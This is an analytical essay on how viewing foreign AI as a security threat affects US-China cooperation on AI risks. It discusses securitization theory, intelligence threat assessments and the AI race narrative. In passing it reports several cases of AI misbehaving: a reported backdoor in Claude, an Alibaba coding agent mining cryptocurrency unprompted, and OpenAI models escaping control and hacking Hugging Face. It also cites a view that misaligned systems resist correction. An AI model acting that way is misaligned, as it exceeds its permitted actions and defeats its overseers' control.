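# Foreign AI as a national security threat, and how that view affects international cooperation on AI risks

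## The argument and the terms it needs

Foreign AI is any artificial intelligence (AI) model, service or chip that another state, or a company in that state, develops or controls. Governments increasingly treat it as a national security threat that a rival could use to spy, sabotage or steal. The United States and China, which lead the world in AI, each view the other's AI this way. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology from their systems, according to *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Some weeks earlier, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) described similar Chinese actions. The China National Vulnerability Database had reported a backdoor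 (hidden behaviour that anyone who knows the trigger can set off) in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and the e-commerce group Alibaba had banned Claude from internal use.

Some dangers of AI have little to do with which state is ahead. Terrorists could use a model to design a pathogen, and a model could act against the wishes of the people who run it. Officials on both sides acknowledge this, and in September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on the subject. People disagree about how far the view of foreign AI as a threat gets in the way of such cooperation. The argument that it does has three premises:

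1. Security establishments (the intelligence services, defence ministries and security officials who assess threats and advise leaders on them) give priority to dangers with a hostile actor behind them.
2. They see foreign AI as an instrument of such an actor, much as they see its hackers.
3. Measures against a hostile actor, such as denial, secrecy and exclusion, work against joint research and disclosure.

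Therefore the view of foreign AI as a threat limits cooperation on risks that both sides share.

Some security thinkers recommend giving priority to the threat from hostile actors. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) proposed an intelligence and defence agenda that would go far beyond the safety of commercial products and prepare the United States for "what the worst people in the world might do" with advanced models. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* also reasons from security, but it argues that a country should not race because losing control of a very powerful system would endanger the country that built it.

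Protective measures can conflict with joint work. Suppose that a laboratory discovers which questions lead its model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Developers everywhere could use those questions to test their own models for the same fault. But the list also shows what the model can do, so an officer guarding against a rival's weapons programme has good reason to keep it secret. McGurk (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warns more generally that joint safety research may advance dangerous capabilities, pass on sensitive information or open opportunities for harm. These risks vary by area, and McGurk finds that work on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable even between rivals. The conclusion is therefore that the threat view limits cooperation without ruling it out.

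The argument also leaves open whether the fear is justified. Judging a rival to be hostile could block joint research whether or not the judgement is accurate.

### Who makes the argument

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has made the fullest version of this argument. Xiao's *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), published in March by the website China-US Focus, describes how American policymakers came to regard AI first as a general-purpose technology, then as a core technology of national competition and finally as a national security priority. Xiao calls this change securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a matter of survival that justifies exceptional measures. In Xiao's account, the American and Chinese governments understand that they share certain risks, including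 loss of control in military AI and the misuse of generative models. But officials first ask whether a joint proposal would help the other side, and shared concerns rarely turn into practical work.

Xiao also believes that Western security practice treats trust as something rules and transparency can build gradually, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a condition for engaging at all. If that is right, Chinese officials who accepted an American offer to build trust through disclosure would have to disclose information before they had the trust they usually expect first.

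Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao (2026) warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult when people see every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss. By September, Xiao was criticizing American officials for wanting to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Chinese officials for calling for technical talks without publishing a clear agenda for them.

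In the Global Times opinion article, the director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University in Shanghai blames only the American side, and asks how much room for shared security remains if American policymakers treat China's technological progress as a threat to their country's survival. This version of the argument suits China's bargaining position. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese negotiators have often asked for looser controls on chip exports as a condition for talking about AI. The same article shows that China's own security establishment reasons in the way the Fudan director objects to. Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, wrote in September 2026 that "hostile forces" were spreading political rumours with AI-generated content and that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

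In the West, the argument usually includes a claim about who profits from treating foreign AI as a threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used the fear of losing to China to win military contracts and resist regulation, and argues that the race narrative is undermining international cooperation. It gives an example from the summer of 2025, when the US government released an AI plan whose first line spoke of a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. An earlier essay, *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024), argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps to bring that contest about.

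These Western versions depend more than Xiao's on the threat being exaggerated. Even well-documented commercial motives do not prove that it is, because a company can profit from a true warning.

Daniel Remler disagrees with all of them. He coordinated AI policy in a State Department technology office from 2023 to 2025 and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Arab 48's *تقرير* (2026) summarises in Arabic, he says that separating safety talks from rivalry is an attractive idea but an imaginary one. He argues that Chinese diplomats have long used such talks to portray American export controls as the main barrier to cooperation, and that the United States should increase the pressure on China outside the talks. If Remler is right, cooperation is limited by the conflict of interests, and describing foreign AI in gentler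 words would change little. Xiao accepts part of this, since *Inflection Point* dismisses "strategic mutual trust" in AI as unrealistic and supports only narrow technical cooperation. The remaining disagreement is over how much the framing adds to a rivalry that would exist without it.

### What states mean by hacking

Hacking means entering a computer system without its owner's permission. States hack for four main purposes. In espionage, they read secrets, such as diplomatic messages. In theft, they copy something valuable, such as a chip design, so they can use it. In sabotage, they damage a system or stop it from working. They may also place access in advance, leaving a way in or dormant code that they can use in a later crisis.

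The US government's definition of an "advanced persistent threat" covers this whole range. It describes an adversary with great expertise and resources who may want to steal data, cause damage or plant attack capabilities for future activation. A glossary from the National Academies, the scientific advisory bodies of the United States, adopts this definition and gives as an example Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* lists more recent cases of espionage, including Chinese operations against Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies, the last of them so severe that US officials advised the public to switch to encrypted messaging.

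Access placed in advance is the hardest of these to judge because it does no damage at first, so the defender has to infer what the other side intends to do with it. Officials face the same difficulty with a foreign AI product that works well today.

States usually respond to hacking by removing the suspect's equipment, barring its suppliers and keeping more of their own work secret. They also accuse and punish. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency publicly accused Chinese AI laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already suggested sanctions. States can also warn each other privately. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes how the US and Russian centres for reducing nuclear risk took on cyber crises as well in 2013, and how Barack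 Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Such a warning requires very little trust, and much less than joint research does, because the sender reveals only that it has noticed something and can keep its methods and weak points secret.

### Threat, hazard, misuse and misalignment

A threat is a danger posed by an actor with the intent and the means to do harm, such as a foreign intelligence service that has orders to enter a power company's network and the tools to do it. A hazard is a danger that needs no hostile actor, such as the power company's own software misreading a sensor and cutting off power to a city.

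Official usage is less consistent. In its Risk Lexicon, DHS (2010) explains that a threat is directed at something while a hazard is not, and that a threat combines intent with capability. But the lexicon's formal definition of a threat also includes natural occurrences. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, reproduces that definition in its training material. The lexicon also classifies cyber attacks as an "intentional hazard". The glossary of PNNL, a US national laboratory, is closer to the strict sense because it links threats to malicious intent and technological hazards to accidents and failures.

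A worked example in the DHS lexicon shows why the distinction affects policy. Some system will suffer damage if an attack succeeds or if a natural disaster strikes. An attack succeeds only if someone attempts it (probability 0.05), the guards fail to stop it (0.1) and the security equipment fails as well (0.3):

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0015

The disaster has a probability of 0.2. The chance of damage from either cause is then

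1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.0015) = 0.2012

Nearly all of the risk comes from the hazard. The numbers are invented and aren't evidence about AI, but the structure of the example applies to AI. Deterrence can reduce only the attacker's 0.05, because a storm can't be deterred. DHS also notes that human adversaries adapt to the protections they face, whereas natural and technological hazards do not. Keeping defences secret therefore helps against an adversary, but against a hazard it has no benefit and stops others from learning from the accident.

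Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Brookings gives the example of a malicious non-state group or individual using AI design tools to make a pathogen more contagious or deadly. Misuse involves a hostile actor, but often one that both the American and Chinese governments would like to stop.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims other than those its developers or users intended. According to CNAS (2026), an unreliable system may recover from its mistakes, whereas a misaligned one may take sustained action towards the wrong objective and resist correction, and the fault may stay hidden until the system is in real use. In 2025, for example, Alibaba revealed that a coding agent at the company had begun to mine cryptocurrency although nobody had asked it to. No enemy was involved, so misalignment counts as a hazard even where the system's behaviour looks hostile.

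### Four dangers under one name

People who call foreign AI dangerous may mean any of four threats. One is the use of a foreign product at home, which is the concern behind both the DeepSeek order and Alibaba's ban on Claude. Another is a rival using AI to attack, even if that AI is never sold abroad. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), American officials and lawmakers fear that China could use powerful systems to strengthen its surveillance, cyber operations and military decision-making. Chen's remark about cyber weapons expresses the same fear from the Chinese side.

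Another worry is that a rival will steal a country's AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, points out in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of Situational Awareness that a finished model is only a large file on a computer, so a thief who copies it gets the result of the whole investment. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, can be done without breaking into anything, and whether it counts as theft is disputed. In April 2026 the US State Department told its diplomats to raise distillation with foreign governments, while China's commerce ministry defends it as standard industry practice.

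The remaining danger is a rival's AI that escapes its owner's control. This has already happened with American AI. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts how two OpenAI models went out of control in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models. A Chinese open-source model helped with the defence. From Beijing's perspective, the OpenAI models were foreign AI, and a Chinese internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control".

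| Danger | Does it resemble hacking? | Is there a hostile actor? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign product used at home | Yes, if the maker's state uses it to spy or keeps a hidden way in | Suspected; an ordinary defect has none |
| A rival's AI used to attack | Yes; in cyber operations it is hacking with a new tool | Yes |
| One's own AI stolen by a rival | Yes; distillation without a break-in is disputed | Yes |
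| A rival's AI that escapes its owner's control | In its effects only | No |

The analogy with hacking fits three of the dangers fairly well but is misleading for the escaped system, whose break-in may look just like a state operation to the people who discover it. In the May article, Xiao worries that governments will increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent. Some strategists would respond to failures and hostile intent in the same way even if they could tell them apart. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a state endangers every other state if it loses control of a superintelligent AI, that it threatens the survival of its peers if it keeps control, and that in either case other states may sabotage the project before it succeeds.

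## Securitization: how a technology becomes a matter of national security

Xiao applies the idea of securitization to American AI policy. Ole Wæver introduced the idea in the early 1990s and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that it departs from the traditional view that security is objectively given.

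### From a warning to an exceptional measure

Securitization begins when someone with authority, such as a president or an official commission, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value. This valued thing, which scholars call the referent object, is usually the state, but it can also be a culture or all of humanity. The declaration is a speech act, which means that saying the words is itself an action, like making a promise or naming a ship.

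So far the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", which an audience still has to accept. Which audience matters depends on the measure. A government may need to persuade the public before going to war, but may need to persuade only a few officials and legislators to change an export rule. If the audience accepts the move, the government can justify steps that people would normally reject, such as secrecy or bypassing the usual rules for making decisions.

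American AI policy has followed these steps fairly closely. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not prepared for China's progress in AI. The referent object was American security, and the audience was the president and Congress, whom the commission advised. The commission recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them in October 2022.

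The fit is imperfect because export controls are an ordinary legal instrument and the administration suspended no law to use them. Rita Floyd, a critic of the Copenhagen School's definitions, would still count them as securitization. Her *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* doesn't require that an audience approve or that the threat be to survival. It holds that securitization succeeds when an actor identifies a threat, that actor or someone under its instructions then behaves differently, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. The chip controls meet this test if the speaker is the administration, which could act on its own warnings, and not the commission, which could only advise.

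Securitization can also draw attention away from larger sources of harm. Andrej Zwitter and Jaap de Wilde compared deaths from road accidents, about 150,000 a year in 56 countries, with deaths from terrorism, which averaged 5,312 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Terrorism was still a top priority in security policy. The comparison leaves out intent, which a security official would consider essential.

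Other scholars, often associated with the Paris School, point out that officials can turn an issue into a security matter without any dramatic speech, through routine work such as surveillance and record-keeping. Suppose a ministry adds country of origin to its checks on new software and gives Chinese products a second review. The staff now treat Chinese software as suspect every day, though no minister has declared an emergency. Such routines may outlast the speeches. If two presidents agree to speak more warmly about each other's AI, the ministry's checks stay the same until somebody changes them.

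### When humanity needs protection

Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is humanity or another group larger than a state. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), they restate the Copenhagen School's reasons for expecting this to be rare. States and similar groups can easily present each other as threats, but it is hard to find an audience for appeals on behalf of the whole world. Humanity also lacks the outsiders against whom a nation can define itself.

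Nathan Sears, a political scientist, used this idea to explain why states so seldom take extraordinary action to protect humanity. In his dissertation, whose abstract is reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the response depends on the great powers because no world authority can act for humanity. The great powers may act together if they agree that humanity is in danger. But if each puts its national security first, their leaders fear one another more than they fear the shared danger. Sears names three conditions that influence which of these happens: the stability of the distribution of power, the influence of domestic groups that want an issue securitized, and what leaders believe about the threat.

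His first case is the attempt from 1942 to 1946 to bring atomic energy under international control. Leading scientists and many politicians supported the idea. Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar's summary of newer research that builds on Sears. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own until the Americans gave up theirs.

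Sears's second case, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, went better. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that states dismantled their own programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty. The United States, for example, wanted to reduce the chance of its adversaries acquiring such weapons. Sears's third case, AI since 2014, was still unfolding when he wrote.

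The biological case is evidence against concluding from Sears that national security thinking always harms cooperation. Much seems to depend on whether a measure that protects one state also protects the others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give examples from AI. If a government makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, it protects its own citizens and everyone else's. If it makes developers guard their models against Chinese theft, it also keeps those models from terrorists. But if it focuses on getting powerful AI before its rival, both governments have reason to take less care.

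Sears counts a case as a failure when states do too little to remove the danger, so a failure is not separate evidence that their rivalry made the danger worse. That evidence has to come from the case histories, and there are few of them. Uchaev (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, agrees that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, but finds that existing studies do not adequately explain why.

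*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the journal article behind the summary about Truman and Stalin, offers an explanation that depends less on rivalry. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time most of them recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around it and giving it up had become costly. Nuclear deterrence may also make major wars rarer while making the eventual war far worse. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is

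1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A politician with a four-year term has little reason to act on a number like that. The author thinks misaligned AI could pose the same problem, because the risk from each further advance may look small beside the profit. If so, even governments that trusted each other completely might put off dealing with the risk.

Macrosecuritization also carries risks when it succeeds. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears by asking whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed mass surveillance as a way to stop people from developing technologies that could destroy civilization, and a government could justify such surveillance as protecting humanity.

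### A language of threat and a language of risk

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined how influential Americans and American institutions talk about AI, using 25 documents and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They then interpreted the counts using a scheme that separates three ways of talking about a danger.

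| Language | How it presents the danger | What it justifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | The National Security Commission on AI's interim report, 2019 |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Joe Biden's executive order on AI, 2023 |
| Normal politics | A manageable issue | Trade-offs with other goods | A State Department statement, September 2024 |

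The commission's interim report refers to China 696 times. Of the codes applied to its text, 10.67 per cent are for militarization and 3.34 per cent for regulation. In Biden's executive order, militarization accounts for 1.60 per cent and regulation for 20.32 per cent. A 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to Congress, emphasizes threat even more than the commission's, with militarization at 43.7 per cent.

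Most of the scientific and technical statements were made on behalf of humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, warned of catastrophic risks and called for international governance. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement used the language of threat, placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Exceptions included Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and the conservative policy programme Project 2025, which both presented China as the danger.

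Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that defence and security bodies speak of threats, while most executive departments speak of risks, because their jobs differ. This is plausible, but their main comparison can't establish it. The commission wrote its report during Trump's first term and Biden issued the executive order, so politics could explain the difference equally well. The researchers consider that possibility and leave it open. An order that imposes duties on companies will also naturally contain a lot about regulation.

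The sample is American and includes nothing from Trump's second term. The researchers also can't determine from counting codes whether an audience accepted a warning or whether a decision changed as a result. They recommend the language of risk because they think it suits international agreements better, but they studied what people said about AI and didn't measure how well states cooperated.

### How the "race with China" reached Washington

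In the United States, the threat is usually described as a race with China. Transformer traces this framing to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles reacted immediately. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI race with the space race in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

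Other companies used the race with China to argue against regulation or for more military spending on AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Its request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a contract worth $249 million in 2022. In 2024 a website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would let China take the lead.

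The same frame has supported opposite policies. Some officials in the Biden administration believed that the first country to reach AGI might gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Anthropic supported the restrictions. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that America would win if the world ran on American technology, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the restrictions misguided. Neither side had to deny that there was a race, because they were arguing about how to win it. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, faults the Copenhagen School for leaving out this kind of fight, in which rival coalitions answer each other's appeals.

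Transformer's history is good evidence that companies spread the frame and profited from it, but weaker evidence that they created it. China's 2017 plan was real, and companies that won contracts after issuing warnings may have won them for other reasons. Some of the people behind the Biden-era controls had no chips or models to sell. Jason Matheny, who worked at the commission and later in the White House, had studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research organisations that influenced the policy. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

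Transformer also argues that China is not racing to build AGI in the way Americans imagine. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and its five-year plan of March 2026 contains only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state AGI project would require. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and the government would be unlikely to reveal a secret AGI project in an economic plan.

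### AGI realism and its critics

Aschenbrenner's doctrine for the AI race, which he calls AGI realism, has three tenets: superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a matter of national security, America must lead, and America must not mishandle it.

People can argue for this view without hating China. Suppose superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage that even nuclear weapons could not offset, and neither country could check whether the other had stopped working on it. A government that paused would then depend on its rival's word for its survival. If the rival kept working, the government that paused might have no chance to correct its mistake.

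A lead could also give a country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner argues that a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure its systems were under control, while a country one or two months ahead could not. He cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, because the United States used its strong position to offer other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building bombs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related proposal in 2024. As Transformer describes it, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' chips, then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies.

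Critics who draw on Sears think such talk feeds the race. They argue that a project as large as the one Aschenbrenner wants would be so expensive that a government would pay for it only if it already believed its survival was at stake. Without that belief, AGI might arrive later, and states would give up less by agreeing not to build it.

These critics also doubt that a country with a lead would use it to work on safety. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. A security establishment that believes it is in a race may not notice that it is winning. Its rival may also attack before the leader's advantage becomes overwhelming.

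Other critics question whether a lead in AI would give the United States lasting control. The country lost in Afghanistan despite vastly better technology, and at the height of its power in the 1990s it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. A temporary lead would become permanent only if superintelligence were so much more powerful than the systems just below it that nobody could catch up.

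The Afghan example is a weak objection, because the United States used only a fraction of its strength there and an AGI realist can answer that superintelligence would make victory easy. The danger of a first strike is a stronger objection because it follows from the realists' own premise, since the greater the advantage they expect, the more reason a rival has to prevent it.

That premise also gives both governments a reason to agree not to build superintelligence. Such an agreement would need monitoring good enough to expose a secret project, and the critics mostly assume that such monitoring is possible. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether compliance can be verified and on how sudden the final advance would be. One critic concedes that if the advance were very sudden, an American victory would clearly be better than a Chinese one, though the prospect of such an advance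 could also set off a race without limits.

### Constructed threats and real ones

The main weakness of securitization theory is that it provides no way to distinguish invented threats from real ones. Its founders did not design it to do so, since a securitizing move succeeds whenever it persuades its audience. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush convinced most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, although Iraq had no such weapons. Governments can also overlook real threats. They traditionally paid little attention to energy dependence as a security problem, and Russia's recent wars have shown that it deserved more.

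Showing how companies and officials constructed the Chinese AI threat does not prove it false, because people also have to describe real threats before a state can act on them.

The same applies to dangers from AI itself. The Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction was also a securitizing move, and some of the companies that warn of such dangers sell AI. Sears's claim that the great powers had failed to protect humanity depends on his belief that the dangers were real. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) likewise treats nuclear war as an objective danger. A writer who calls the threat from China constructed and the threat from AI real needs evidence for both judgements, which securitization theory does not provide.

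Floyd has tried to repair this weakness with a theory of just securitization, summarised in *Symposium introduction*, that separates morally justified cases from unjustified ones. But Rataj (2022) observes in *Beyond Floyd’s Just Securitization Theory* that the distinction depends on identifying "real existential threats", so someone still has to establish whether a threat is real. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* also finds no coherent method behind securitization research, though scholars have applied the theory to subjects as different as migration and AIDS.

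People can check at least some of the facts about foreign AI directly. Engineers can test whether a product sends data abroad, and lawyers can examine whether its maker must obey an intelligence service. Securitization theory is more useful for predicting that officials who have accepted a threat will keep more secrets and tolerate less debate. The remedy depends on whether they are right. Better information might loosen restrictions that rest on a false alarm, but if the threat is real, governments will have to find ways to cooperate safely even with a hostile partner.

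## Why security agencies rank rival states above dangers that come from AI itself

The argument's first premise is that security agencies prioritize dangers with a hostile actor behind them. Most of their reasoning is secret, but they publish some of it. American intelligence agencies give Congress an unclassified threat assessment every year, and in September 2026 China's minister of state security published an article on the risks of AI. In both, AI appears mainly as something that others could use against the country.

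### Fifteen sentences on AI

The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, a joint report by America's intelligence agencies, is more than thirty pages long (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Its chapter on AI has about 370 words, and about six of its fifteen sentences concern competition between countries. The agencies call China the most capable competitor and write that it aims to replace the United States as the world leader in AI by 2030. They credit it with a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and a growing number of foreign partnerships. They also explain why governments now want to design and make advanced chips at home.

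The chapter discusses control in two sentences. It first states that humans must keep control of the machines and of how people use AI. Then, after listing military and intelligence uses that include choosing targets, designing weapons and steering uncrewed vehicles, it warns that these uses carry risks and that engineers must reduce the risk of "AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely. The chapter does not mention misalignment or suggest that a model might resist the people trying to correct it.

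The agencies usually give a likelihood when they write about adversaries, but not when they write about losing control of AI. They write, for example, that China's army "probably" is making steady but uneven progress on what it would need to seize Taiwan, and that hostile hackers "almost certainly" will continue their operations. Their statements about losing control also give no date or responsible party. An official dividing a budget could compare the danger from Chinese hackers with that from North Korean hackers, but could not compare either with the danger of losing control of an AI system.

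Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI has a much larger place in the new assessment than in the previous two. According to the article, the agencies treat AI less as an actor in its own right than as a force that shapes familiar actors, such as China, Russia and terrorist groups. They therefore worry about AI mainly because it makes existing enemies more dangerous.

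### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the agencies discussed AI together with biotechnology and were concerned that both were spreading too fast for companies and governments to shape norms (Taylor, 2024, *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*). They also mentioned unintended consequences of AI, but their examples were deepfakes, misinformation, computer viruses and new chemical weapons, which are mostly things that people would make with it. The same year's assessment covered drought, El Niño and outbreaks of bird flu, so the agencies were willing to report on dangers that nobody intends.

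The next edition, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), sorted threats "by actor or perpetrator", which left little room for such dangers. It covered criminals and terrorists first, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI had no chapter of its own and appeared mainly in the discussion of China's technology. The agencies wrote that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance, healthcare and weapons, and that its army probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks.

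The treatment of COVID-19 shows how arranging a document by perpetrator affects its coverage of a hazard. The agencies disagree about whether the virus came from nature or a research-related accident, but neither explanation requires intent to harm. In 2024 they discussed its origin under health security, but in 2025 they moved it to the chapter on China, where they blamed the Chinese government for silencing doctors and refusing to cooperate fully with investigators. The complaint is relevant because hiding an outbreak makes it worse. But a chapter on China is unlikely to address how laboratories everywhere, including American ones, could prevent accidents.

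An AI accident would also be hard to place on a list of foreign perpetrators. Analysts could report it under China if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, but the list would have no entry for the same accident at an American laboratory.

In 2026 the agencies gave up this arrangement. They put threats to the American homeland first, sorted the rest by type and region, and gave AI its own chapter. That year's edition has only two sentences on whether people will keep control of AI, but this is an advance on the two earlier editions, whose main passages on AI don't discuss the subject.

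### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's foreign intelligence and its secret police. He begins an article in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, by describing AI as the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translated by David Cowhig, 2026). He wants China to mobilise the whole nation's resources and rely on its own technology, with innovation as the driving force and security as the minimum requirement.

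Chen then lists six risks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the first is a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. His example is the AI-generated political rumours mentioned in the first section. The other five in Martin's account are:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- espionage and leaks of data
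- American technology controls and alleged monopolies
- algorithmic decisions in "social governance"
- the effect of AI on military operations

Most of these risks involve an enemy or a rival. The exception is algorithmic decision-making, because a faulty system could treat Chinese citizens badly without any foreign involvement.

In the passage on cyberattacks, Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in what hackers can do. He doesn't accuse anyone of using them against China, so the reader has to infer intent from the fact that the models are American. The American agencies made a similar inference in 2025, when they wrote that China's army "probably" planned to use language models for deception.

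Chen leaves out China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies. As Martin describes the article, Chen also criticises foreign export controls without considering whether China's actions might have prompted them. The American agencies are a little more candid, acknowledging that America's lead in AI is driving other powers to build their own AI. Elsewhere in the assessment, they predict that better protection for American satellites will create a "security dilemma" for competitors, in which a measure one state takes for its own safety makes others feel less safe.

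Chen's list of six risks does not include loss of control. He published it about two months after OpenAI's models had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, so he had a recent example of a dangerous American system that nobody had deliberately used against a target. One day after his article appeared in the internet regulator's journal, the regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which names loss of control as a core risk. The framework is non-binding guidance, although Chinese law already requires public AI services to pass a security review.

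American defence bodies and civilian departments may describe AI differently because of their jobs or because of politics. In China, Chen and the regulator serve the same leadership and published a day apart, so their jobs explain why they describe AI differently better than politics does. However, one pair of documents can't show how general this pattern is.

### Why an enemy comes first

One likely reason is that analysts know how to study intent. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community says its role is to give early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". The agencies consider both throughout the assessment. They judge that al-Qaeda and ISIS still want to attack the United States but have lost much of their strength, and that Iran still intends to attack American networks even though it struggled to defend its own against Israel in 2025.

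This method is harder to apply to a misaligned model. Its developers don't want it to misbehave, so intercepting their messages would reveal no plan. The model's tendencies may show up only when engineers test it, and most of those engineers work for private companies. The agencies' interest in intent is documented, but the claim that it leads them to give less weight to misalignment is an inference.

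The agencies also say they focus on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". A short horizon can keep a growing danger low on the list for a long time. Suppose a serious attack by a rival has a 5 per cent chance of happening every year, while an equally serious accident with AI has a 0.5 per cent chance this year that doubles annually. A ranking based only on the year ahead would put the attack first for four years.

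| Year | Attack by a rival | AI accident | Higher on a one-year view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | Attack |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | Attack |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | Attack |
| 4 | 5% | 4% | Attack |
| 5 | 5% | 8% | Accident |

These numbers are invented. An agency that looked one year ahead would rank the attack above the accident four times and be right each time. But if a safeguard against the accident took three years to build, work on it would have to start by the beginning of year 2, when the attack was still five times as likely as the accident.

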